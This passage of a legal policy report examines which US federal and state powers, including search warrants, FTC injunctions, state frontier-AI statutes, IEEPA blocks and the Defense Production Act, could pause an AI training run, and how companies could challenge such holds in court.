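Agents can use criminal law even when there is no foreign customer, but only to investigate a suspected crime. For example, a developer might have broken into other companies' computers to get training data, or might be training a voice-cloning model for a gang that defrauds pensioners. A judge could then issue a warrant for servers that contain evidence of the crime or are tools for committing it. Agents normally have up to 14 days to carry out the warrant.

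The warrant stops training only if agents take the machines or switch them off, which is realistic for a criminal group with a few servers in an office but not for the largest runs. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra. With eight GPUs per server, which is common, that would be more than 12,500 servers. Agents would more likely copy the checkpoints and logs and leave the run going. If the developer rents the chips, removing them could also interrupt the work of other customers who aren't under suspicion.

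Agents have reason to be careful about seizing computers that a business needs. In 1990 the Secret Service took computers from Steve Jackson Games, a Texas publisher, while investigating a hacker who worked there. Prosecutors never charged the company, which nearly went out of business. In 1993 a federal judge awarded it about $50,000 in damages, far less than an AI company could lose in a day if agents seized its computers.

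### Injunctions against crimes

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and it doesn't require removing the machines. Under section 1345 of title 18, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to stop certain frauds, including wire fraud, before any criminal conviction. The court can issue a restraining order while the case is pending.

The Justice Department has used this power against running software. In 2011, a federal court in Connecticut let it replace the servers that criminals used to control Coreflood, a program they had installed on hundreds of thousands of computers to steal banking details. The court also let it send the infected computers a command to stop the program. A court can therefore halt a computation that is part of a fraud, probably including the voice-cloning run.

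The argument for halting training is much weaker against a laboratory that has lied to its investors about safety tests. The false statements may be wire fraud, but a court could stop the fraud by forbidding the company to repeat them or raise more money. To halt the training as well, prosecutors would have to show that the run itself furthered the fraud.

A less familiar law, section 177 of title 18, lets the government seek an injunction against developing a biological weapon or preparing to do so. If a group were training a model to design a pathogen for an attack, the run could count as preparation. The Institute for Law & AI lists the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act, which created this power, among the less promising laws for overseeing frontier AI in general. That seems right, because a developer isn't preparing a weapon just because its chatbot can provide dangerous biological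 information.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, it can ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction if it has reason to believe a company is breaking the law or is about to. The judge weighs the FTC's chances of winning the case and the effects of an order on the company and the public. If the FTC hasn't yet started its own case, it must do so within the time the judge sets, at most 20 days, or the injunction lapses.

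This procedure is close to what a hold on training would need, because the order comes before a final finding and has a built-in deadline. The Supreme Court narrowed section 13(b) in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), but only by ruling that the FTC can't use it to recover money. The Institute for Law & AI counts the FTC's consumer protection powers among the more promising existing authorities.

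Connecting the run to a consumer is difficult. The connection is clearest when a company trains on photographs or messages after promising its users that it would not. A judge could forbid any further use of that data. Because engineers can't simply remove it from a half-trained model, the company might have to abandon the run or go back to a checkpoint from before it added the data. The order against Everalbum went further by requiring the company to delete finished models, but that order came at the end of the case and was not temporary.

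If a company falsely advertises that it tests all its models for dangerous abilities, the FTC can stop the advertising, but stopping the training is harder. The FTC could call the training unfair, but it would have to show that the training causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits don't outweigh the injury. That is difficult when no consumer has used the model and the people at risk from a cyberattack may not be the company's customers.

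### Electricity and communications

A large training run needs a great deal of electricity, but the federal emergency power over electricity is poorly suited to cutting it off. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy give orders during a war or an emergency such as a power shortage, but Congress wrote it to keep electricity flowing. The Secretary can tell utilities to generate, deliver or exchange power, which is nearly the opposite of disconnecting a customer because of what its computers are doing. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used this section to let grid operators call on backup generators at data centers, and a data center running on its own generators can keep training.

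The Federal Power Act also covers attacks on the grid. Once the President has declared a grid security emergency, the Secretary can issue orders lasting up to 15 days to protect the system. Officials might be able to use such an order to disconnect a data center from which an AI system was attacking power plants, but they could not plausibly use one against a developer whose next model might be capable of such an attack. State rules have similar limits. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, including data centers, to reduce demand when the grid is short of power, whatever they are computing.

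Communications law is an even weaker basis for stopping a training run. Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close radio stations during a war or another national emergency, and wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Even if a court accepted that a data center was a wire communication facility, cutting its outside line could leave the run going and prevent engineers from supervising it, because training depends mainly on the connections between chips inside the building.

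Both kinds of order would also affect everyone else who uses the site, which might include a hospital or bank renting servers in the same building. Neither would deal with the checkpoints, which remain on the disks when the power goes off.

### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. Perez concludes that state AI statutes require reporting, assessment or disclosure but don't let officials interrupt a system.

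California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has no procedure for suspending a training run, even after a developer reports an imminent danger. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer doesn't follow its own framework.

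New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar model and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they could have continued training it. The governor and legislature later replaced that version with a text closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. An auditor may discover a dangerous run sooner than a regulator would, but the discovery alone would not give anyone authority to stop it.

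State attorneys general also have general powers that predate these laws. California's can seek an injunction against unlawful business practices under the Unfair Competition Law, and New York's can seek one against repeated illegal acts in business under section 63(12) of the Executive Law. A state could argue that a violation of its AI law is such a practice. The natural remedy would be an order to publish the missing document or file the missing report, because that is what the AI law requires. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 matter for AI governance across the country and abroad. How far to use the Unfair Competition Law in this way may become one of those choices.

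California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Before training a covered model, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which the bill defined to include stopping the training and shutting down any copies of the model under their control. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed the same ability for their customers' runs.

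SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue and ask the court for an injunction, but it would not have let a state official order a shutdown without going to court. The judge could have relied on a law that expressly covered training and required the developer to have the means to stop. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

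### Example: a US laboratory on its own chips

Suppose a California laboratory is training its next model in a data center that it owns. The laboratory has promised in its safety framework to suspend any run in which the model reaches a certain level of hacking ability, and to resume only after improving its security. An employee tells the state attorney general that the model reached that level three weeks ago and that training is still going on.

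If the employee is right, the laboratory has violated SB 53 by not following its framework. The state can sue for a penalty, but the maximum of $1 million is small compared with the cost of a frontier run. The attorney general's best chance of stopping the run is to ask a judge to enforce the laboratory's promise under the Unfair Competition Law. That might work, but it would be a new use of the law, and the judge would have to understand the test results well enough to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. The outcome would also depend on how the promise was worded. SB 53 requires a framework but largely lets the developer choose the thresholds, so the state could enforce very little if the laboratory had promised only to "consider appropriate measures."

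Federal officials have even fewer options. The laboratory has no foreign customer, so section 744.6 does not apply. BIS could forbid the laboratory from sending the weights abroad or giving foreign employees access to them. That might slow the work if those employees were essential, but American staff could continue. The violation of SB 53 is not a federal crime and doesn't justify a federal search warrant. Prosecutors could investigate if the laboratory had lied to investors about its security, and the FTC could act if it had misled consumers, but in both cases the simplest remedy would be to stop the false statements rather than the training run.

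There is also no cloud provider for BIS to write to. In the Virginia example, BIS could stop the run by writing to the provider, which controlled the chips and had no stake in the model. Here the developer controls the chips, the weights and the staff, so an official would have to order the developer itself to stop, and Congress has not given any official that authority. This would be true even if the domestic model were the more dangerous of the two.

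### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped training several times between July and September 2026. The company itself decided whether to stop, which training to stop, and when its new safeguards were good enough to continue. Officials who thought it had restarted too early could have said so publicly or asked it to wait. They could also have threatened to send an export letter like the one Anthropic received, which would have made the finished model much less valuable by cutting off foreign customers. A developer might well give in to such a threat, but it could lawfully refuse and continue the run.

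## How do the President's emergency powers differ from specific statutory powers?

Like the specific powers, the President's emergency powers over the economy come from statutes, but Congress wrote those statutes in general terms to cover threats it could not foresee. The two that matter most for AI are the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President block transactions involving a foreign interest, and the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets him make companies put government orders first. Neither clearly lets him stop an American company from training a model on its own chips.

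### The steel seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so he ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman claimed the power to do this as President and commander in chief, not under a statute. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

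Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, which judges now use more than the majority opinion. He sorted presidential acts into three categories by what Congress had done. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends on the circumstances. The President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, because he then wins only if the Constitution gives the decision to him alone.

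Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes. It had also passed other laws that set out procedures for taking property, including the DPA, then less than two years old. The government told the Court that the DPA procedure was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis, but the majority did not accept urgency as a reason to bypass it.

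If the President ordered a California laboratory to halt a training run and cited only the Constitution, the government would argue that Congress has been silent about training, which would put the order in the twilight zone. The laboratory could answer that the DPA once included a power to requisition property and that Congress let it expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense describes. The AI Kill Switch Act would not help either side much, because a bill still in committee doesn't show whether Congress approves or rejects the power. The President would have a better case if an AI system were attacking the power grid, because he could claim the power to repel an attack.

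An order under IEEPA or the DPA falls in Jackson's strongest category if the statute covers it, so most disputes are about the statute's wording. A specific power, such as the power to detain an export, leaves little to dispute, but the government and the company can each have a plausible reading of a general one. A restriction can also move from one kind of authority to the other. The export rules depended on IEEPA from 2001 to 2018 because the previous export statute had lapsed. Congress then gave them their own permanent basis in ECRA.

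### Blocking property during an investigation

Before using IEEPA, the President must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and declare a national emergency. He can do both in a day, without asking a court or Congress. He can also use an emergency already in force, such as the one President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks, if the new order deals with the same threat. He may then act against property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest".

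The President's power to "block during the pendency of an investigation", listed in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, is the closest thing in American emergency law to a hold. Congress added these words in October 2001 through section 106 of the USA PATRIOT Act, according to the notes in a compilation of the statute, *IEEPA* (2010). Blocking property means freezing it, which is more like detaining it than seizing it. The owner keeps title, but nobody may move, sell or use the property without a license from the Treasury Department.

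The Treasury soon used this power, freezing the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Islamic charity in Illinois, in December 2001 while it investigated possible links to terrorism. It did not designate the charity as a supporter of terrorism until October 2002. IEEPA sets no deadline for finishing such an investigation, and the government may show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the owner of the frozen property. Judges later found constitutional faults in how the Treasury froze some other charities' property, but Congress has not added a time limit.

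Global Relief, a charity, also argued that its property did not meet the requirement of a foreign interest, because it was an Illinois corporation and owned the property itself. The federal appeals court in Chicago disagreed in 2002, holding that the requirement depends on who benefits from the property, not who holds legal title. An American company's property can therefore meet the requirement if foreigners benefit from it.

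Congress added an exception to IEEPA in 1988 and widened it in 1994. The President may not use the statute to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok, largely because users exchange such material through it.

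### What a block would reach

A block would work well against chips. In the earlier example of 27 servers bound for Singapore, the foreign buyer has an interest in the servers once it has bought them, so the President could freeze them in any American warehouse, along with the trader's bank accounts. For an ordinary export, this adds little to what officers can already do under ECRA. A block would be more useful against chips that a foreign company owns and keeps in an American data center, since those chips are not about to leave the country.

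Model weights are a harder case. A foreign company that has bought a copy has an interest in it, but the developer would argue that a file of numbers falls under the exception for informational material. The government could answer that weights are a working part of a machine and have little in common with a film or a newspaper. It could also argue that the exception does not protect certain material under national security export controls, though that argument was stronger before November 2026, when BIS deleted its entry for model weights. No court has decided whether the exception covers weights. The exception applies whether or not the export is commercial, so a developer could also invoke it for a private sale to one buyer, where a free-speech argument would be much weaker.

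Whether emergency powers can stop a training run depends on who the customer is. The Delaware company that rents 4,000 chips in Virginia has a Chinese parent that would benefit from the finished model, so the Treasury could probably treat the company's cloud account and checkpoints as property with a foreign interest. Freezing both would stop the run and keep the unfinished model where it is. Officials would need only a declared emergency that covers the threat, and they could investigate the model's purpose afterwards. Under section 744.6 of the export rules, they would have to show that the model was meant for military intelligence.

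IEEPA does not cover a California laboratory training its own model on its own chips, for two reasons. The threat comes from inside the United States, and the property has no obvious foreign owner or beneficiary. The government might cite the Global Relief case to argue that foreign investors, such as the Japanese company SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, benefit from the model. But a shareholder normally owns shares in a company, not its computers. If one foreign shareholder were enough, the President could use IEEPA to control almost any large listed company in America, and a court would be reluctant to read the statute that way.

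### The tariff ruling

President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country, relying on the power IEEPA gives the President to "regulate" importation. On February 20, 2026, in its first ruling on the use of IEEPA for tariffs, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the statute does not authorize them.

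Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the statute's list of powers does not mention tariffs or duties. Congress has given many agencies the power to regulate, but the government could not name another statute in which that power includes the power to tax. The majority treated each verb on the list as a separate action that a President might take against foreign parties or Americans engaged in foreign commerce. Blocking during an investigation is one of those actions, so the ruling leaves that power intact. The dissent noted that nobody in the case disputed the President's power to impose a total embargo on a country's goods, according to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*.

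Three of the six justices in the majority, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a President who claims a power of vast economic and political importance needs clear authorization from Congress. They saw no exception for emergency statutes. The other three, Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the ordinary reading of the text was enough, so there was no majority for applying the doctrine to IEEPA.

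An order to halt an American laboratory's training would have two of the features that troubled those three justices. No President has used IEEPA in that way since Congress passed it in 1977, and the economic stakes would be very large. However, a halt to training would not intrude on Congress's power to tax, as the tariffs did, and the Court put great weight on that intrusion. The laboratory's best defense would be the simpler argument that the statute requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property, since all six justices in the majority read its words closely.

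Ball and Frazier (2026) had reached a similar view of IEEPA before the Anthropic letter. In *Kicking the Tires*, they considered whether the President could force American developers to submit their models for review before release. They quickly dismissed IEEPA because courts would probably not accept such a stretched interpretation, and they also thought the DPA was an unlikely basis.

### What remains of the Defense Production Act

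Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. It had seven titles, and Congress kept only Titles I, III and VII when it first renewed the Act in 1953. The four that expired covered requisitioning property, controlling prices and wages, settling labor disputes and restricting credit. Since then Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of "national defense", which now includes preparing for many civilian emergencies.

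**Title I** contains the powers most likely to interrupt a training run. The first, the power to set priorities, lets an official give a government contract a priority rating, and the supplier must fill it before any unrated order. Suppose the Defense Department needs computing power to test defenses against a new kind of cyberattack. It could place a rated order with a cloud provider, and if the provider had no spare chips, it would have to take some from other customers. A customer whose training run lost its chips this way could not sue the provider for obeying the order.

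This would be an expensive and clumsy way to hold a run. The government has to pay for what it orders. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 GPUs would cost

100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4,800,000 a day,

or $144 million for an investigation of 30 days. The government must also want the computing power for national defense. If it ordered 100,000 chips and left them idle, a court could see that the contract was a pretext. The developer would keep its checkpoint and could resume on other machines. A laboratory with its own data center might not have to accept the order at all, because the regulations let a company reject a rated order for a service it does not provide.

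The second power in Title I is allocation, which lets the government decide who gets scarce materials, services or facilities. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI suggests that officials could in theory allocate chips only to companies that meet safety requirements, or order other companies to prioritize work less dangerous than frontier AI.

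Either measure could stop a training run, and federal guidance lists cyberattacks among the threats that justify using Title I. But the institute considers this use of the Act unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used priority ratings to get masks and ventilators made sooner, as Congress intended. Using the same language to stop a company from producing something would reverse that purpose.

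Under **Title III**, the President can make loans, guarantee them, subsidize production or promise to buy the output. He could attach conditions to a subsidy for a chip factory or data center, and a company that accepted them might have to pause on request, but a developer that takes no Title III money would not have that duty.

**Title VII** contains various supporting powers. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies by regulation, subpoena or other means, and a person who willfully refuses can go to prison for up to a year. Officials could use it to find out who is conducting a large training run, on which chips and with what test results. They would need another power to order the run to stop.

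Two other parts of Title VII are more relevant to a hold. Section 708 gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements with the government's approval. The institute notes that laboratories could use such an agreement to pause larger training runs together, which competitors might otherwise hesitate to discuss. Section 721 governs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Since 2018 the committee has been able to suspend a deal while it investigates. It could therefore temporarily stop a foreign firm from obtaining a model by buying the laboratory, but the laboratory could continue training in the meantime.

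### From reporting on safety to removing restrictions

President Biden used the DPA's information power for AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, very powerful models. The companies had to describe their training and its security, who possessed the weights and how they protected them, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Until the department set its own threshold, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

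The department said it had begun collecting reports by late January 2024. Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of defense industries, so a continuing duty to report was new. BIS had last surveyed the American AI sector in 1994. Some Republicans and industry groups argued that the Act was about production, not restriction. The institute considered these objections legally dubious, but acknowledged that using the power so heavily in peacetime raised concerns about executive overreach.

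Ball and Frazier are more skeptical. They think forcing a company to hand over the model itself does not fit any part of the DPA, but that is a bigger demand than requiring a report about a training run, which is much closer to the records and testimony that section 705 covers. No court settled the matter, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even while the order was in force, an official who read an alarming report could not have used section 705 to halt the run.

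In February 2026, the Trump administration threatened to use the DPA for nearly the opposite purpose. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to use the DPA to force the company to comply or to declare it a supply-chain risk. He chose the latter, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

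It is doubtful whether the DPA would have worked. Anthropic could have argued that a model without its restrictions was a product it did not supply, and that it could therefore reject the order. But one administration had used the Act to ask how companies made their models safe, and the next threatened to use it to remove a company's restrictions on its model, so a developer can hardly predict from the Act's text what officials may demand.

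### Whether the Act is in force

The DPA was in force at the beginning of December 2026, but most of it was due to expire on December 11 unless Congress extended it again. It had lapsed in October 2025 before Congress revived it in November. The latest extension was part of a stopgap funding law, which President Trump signed on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. A draft of that law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the Act's expiry from September 30 to December 11. Trump invoked the DPA's subsidy powers for oil production on October 22, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

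As of late November, Congress had yet to write its next stopgap funding bill (Defense Daily's *White House Seeks Exemptions In Next CR For Munitions Boosts*). If the bill doesn't extend the Defense Production Act, the act's priority, allocation and information powers will lapse. Voluntary agreements and foreign investment reviews will continue because their sections are among the few that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

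A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 but let the President use Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. Members of both parties evidently want to narrow the power, but the new condition might not limit the President much because he can declare an emergency himself.

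### Requests to Anthropic and OpenAI

Officials can still make requests of a company when they have no suitable power. In late April 2026 the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos 5, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The objections concerned security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The officials cited no statute. It is not clear how far Anthropic gave way at the time, but by June access had widened and officials had gained a say in who received it, with the government approving a list of 111 organizations.

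Anthropic had good reasons to accommodate the request. Its relations with the administration had only just begun to improve after the dispute over military use (The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026)). Two weeks earlier, the company had been negotiating with the White House about using Mythos in federal agencies (Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026)). At the end of April, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain designation (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). If Anthropic had ignored the request, it might have lost both the improvement in relations and the chance for agencies to use Mythos.

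When officials asked OpenAI in June to delay GPT-5.6, the company had no quarrel with the Pentagon to settle. But the Commerce Department had just taken its rival's best public model offline with a single letter, and OpenAI could expect a similar letter if it refused. It could avoid that risk and still put the model to some use by limiting it to a small group of partners at first. OpenAI complied under protest, so it presumably did not think the delay was necessary.

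Companies can also have their own reasons to cooperate. Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks before a release. They argued that no laboratory would want the public to learn, after a wave of cyberattacks, that it had skipped a federal test. A short, predictable test would also be better for the laboratories than a mandatory review, and might help them avoid one. The argument is sensible, but it assumes a fixed period and published tests, and OpenAI had no assurance of either.

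Officials can also achieve more with a request backed by a threat than by using the threatened power. An export letter to OpenAI could have restricted foreign users, but it could not have forbidden the company to release GPT-5.6 to American citizens. OpenAI agreed to delay the release, which kept the model from most Americans as well.

Requests have weaknesses for the government too. A company can stop complying at any time, and ignoring a request is not an offense. Nor does a request bind a cloud provider, a competitor with an equally dangerous model, or an employee who wants to leak the weights. The company may get no written reasons, no end date and no order that it can ask a court to set aside. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten companies with legal sanctions to make them suppress someone else's speech. A developer might try to extend that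 rule to its models, but it would have to sue officials whose goodwill it needs.

### Speed and arbitrary use

The case for broad emergency powers is strongest when the harm from a delay cannot be undone. If a foreign buyer is about to receive a dangerous model, blocking the transfer even half an hour late is useless, whereas the parties lose only some days of business if the block turns out to be a mistake. The President can also act on secret evidence without first explaining it to Congress or a judge. General wording also allows emergency powers to cover technology that Congress did not foresee. Congress was not thinking about model weights when it passed IEEPA in 1977, but the law may reach some of them.

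The argument against broad emergency powers is that their general wording lets officials choose whom to target and what to demand, as Anthropic found in June. A President could use the same freedom to punish a company for its politics or to protect a competitor. Grabow argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Casey and Rennack report in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024) that some people doubt whether IEEPA's safeguards are strong enough for such broad powers. An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, but renewal is easy, and the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted more than four decades.

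A specific statute can be just as fast as emergency powers, so speed alone does not justify vague powers. The laws behind the Boeing 737 MAX grounding and the Bureau of Industry and Security's temporary denial orders let officials act before a hearing, but they also define what officials may stop. The main advantage of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Defense Production Act (DPA) is that they may cover a danger nobody foresaw. That is somewhat useful for foreign customers and buyers, but much less useful for a domestic training run, where IEEPA does not apply and the DPA is poorly suited.

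| Measure | Trigger | Target | Speed | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order | A risk of forbidden use or diversion for a letter; an imminent violation for a denial order | Exports, releases to foreigners and some services by Americans | The same day | Until BIS withdraws a letter; 180 days, renewable, for a denial order | An administrative appeal against a denial order; limited access to courts |
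| IEEPA block | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Property in which a foreigner has an interest | The same day | No deadline for the investigation; the President must renew the emergency every year | A request to the Treasury or a lawsuit |
| DPA priority or allocation order | A need of national defense, with findings of scarcity for control of a civilian market | Suppliers of the product or service | Usually days | Until the supplier has filled the order or officials withdraw it | An appeal to the agency or a lawsuit |
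| Informal request | None | The company that receives it | As fast as a phone call | As long as the company agrees | No order to appeal against |

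## What must the government show, and can a court lift the hold?

Officials need very little evidence to start most holds. A company that wants one lifted usually has to sue and show that officials exceeded their powers or violated its constitutional rights. Judges have lifted some government halts, but Congress has shielded export orders from most court review. A lawsuit can also easily take longer than the hold.

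### How much evidence officials need

Officers can detain a shipment on a tip alone, but they need probable cause to seize it. Between the two is reasonable suspicion, which requires an officer to name specific facts. In the example of the 27 servers bound for Singapore, finding that the buyer's data center has no lease and no power supply would be enough. Probable cause requires more, though the officer's belief doesn't have to be more likely right than wrong. In most civil cases, a party must prove that its version is more likely true than not. Only a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

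A judge applies a different test before issuing a preliminary injunction, a court order that lasts while a case is pending. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The party asking for the order must show that it is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. It must also show that the balance of hardships favors it and that the order is in the public interest. In *Winter*, environmental groups had obtained limits on the Navy's use of sonar off California, which they feared would injure whales. The Court lifted the limits that the Navy had contested, because a mere possibility of harm is not enough and the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm to whales.

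Prosecutors who ask a judge to stop a training run because the model might turn out to be dangerous could fail for the same reason. Courts often relax the requirement of irreparable harm when a statute expressly lets the government seek an injunction, but the government must still show a probable violation. If BIS has already stopped the activity by letter, the company is asking for the injunction, so it has to meet the test.

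| What officials need | Holds that require it |
|---|---|
| No stated level of proof | Detention of a shipment; "is informed" letter; IEEPA block during an investigation |
| Evidence of an imminent violation, which BIS presents to a senior official | Temporary denial order |
| Probable cause | Seizure of chips; search warrant; emergency restraining order on property subject to forfeiture |
| Likely success in court and, usually, likely irreparable harm | Preliminary injunction against a developer or provider |

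In an ordinary civil forfeiture, the government must prove its case. When it seizes chips under the customs rules, which also govern seizures under the 1917 export law, it only has to show probable cause. The owner must then prove that the chips are not subject to forfeiture.

The Constitution limits how long officials can keep goods before going to court. In *United States v. $8,850* (1983), customs officers seized the money from a traveler who had failed to declare it, and the government waited 18 months before suing to forfeit it. The Supreme Court considered the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner had asked for a quick decision and whether the delay had damaged her defense. It accepted the 18 months, largely because a criminal investigation was under way. An exporter whose servers the government is holding should therefore demand a decision early and in writing,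 but can't expect the courts to consider a few months too long.

### Why export orders are hard to challenge

Companies usually sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence. But section 4821 of title 50, part of ECRA, exempts export controls from most of the APA, including its provisions on judicial review. A company that receives an "is informed" letter therefore can't ask a judge to set it aside simply because the evidence was weak.

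The export regulations generally give the company 45 days to appeal to the Commerce Department Under Secretary who heads BIS, and the order remains in force unless the Under Secretary suspends it. This appeal is a weak safeguard against a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, because the Commerce Secretary signed that letter and the Under Secretary works for him.

Otherwise, the company can claim that the order violates the Constitution or that the department acted outside its statute (*ultra vires*). Judges have said that *ultra vires* claims rarely succeed, and *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022) shows why. In 2020 BIS put a textile company in Xinjiang on its trade blacklist, citing forced labor. The company argued that ECRA does not let the department blacklist anyone over human rights. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the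 listing. Because Congress had ruled out ordinary review, the company had to show that the department had plainly exceeded a clear limit in the statute. The court read ECRA's reference to threats to foreign policy as broad enough to cover forced labor.

FedEx lost a similar case in the same court that year. It had argued that the department could not punish a carrier that did not know the contents of a package it delivered violated the export rules. Carriers therefore have good reason to obey a BIS request to hold a crate, even if they doubt the request is justified.

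Anthropic could have argued in June that using a hosted model is not an export. Rozenshtein also doubted that it is one, but he called the government's legal framework "facially plausible". In an ordinary case, a plausible interpretation can lose to a better one, but under the standard in *Esquel*, a plausible interpretation would probably be enough for the government to win.

Congress did not exempt Treasury blocks under IEEPA in the same way, so the owner of frozen property can make the ordinary APA arguments. This is surprising because one might expect courts to have less control over an emergency statute like IEEPA than over permanent trade regulation.

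### Frozen property and the right to answer

Cases about charities whose money the Treasury froze are the best guide to the constitutional claims. In February 2006 the Treasury froze about $1 million belonging to KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, Ohio, while it investigated the charity's suspected links to Hamas. In *KindHearts v. Geithner*, a federal judge ruled in August 2009 that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment that required probable cause and a warrant. The judge also ruled that the Treasury had violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, by not explaining its suspicions or giving the charity a real chance to answer them.

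By then the freeze had lasted three and a half years. In 2010 the judge gave the government a chance to show that it had had probable cause all along, rather than ordering the Treasury to return the money. The two sides eventually settled, and the charity closed.

*Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012) matters more for AI companies because the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal judges in California, where many of these companies are based. The Treasury froze an Oregon charity's assets in February 2004 and designated it as a supporter of terrorism seven months later. The Ninth Circuit held that officials should have obtained a warrant and told the charity all their reasons. It said they should also have looked for a way to let the charity answer the secret evidence, such as an unclassified summary or review by a lawyer with a security clearance. But the court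 upheld the designation because it found enough evidence and thought telling the charity more would not have changed the result.

Courts disagree about whether a freeze is a seizure. In 2002 a federal judge in Washington ruled that it was not, in a case about another charity, the Holy Land Foundation. A developer ordered to halt training would have more difficulty arguing that a seizure had occurred, because it would keep its chips and lose only the right to use them for one purpose. Its argument would be stronger if officials also froze the checkpoint.

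In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that before taking Ralls's property, the government had to notify the company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Ralls, a Delaware company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near a Navy training area. The committee told it to stop construction, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the court held that Ralls could still challenge the fairness of the procedure. Ralls had no right to see classified evidence, and the President remained free to reach the same decision after a proper procedure.

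The company in the earlier example that rents 4,000 chips in Virginia is also a Delaware company with Chinese owners, so it could claim the same rights. A foreign buyer with no presence in the United States might have none.

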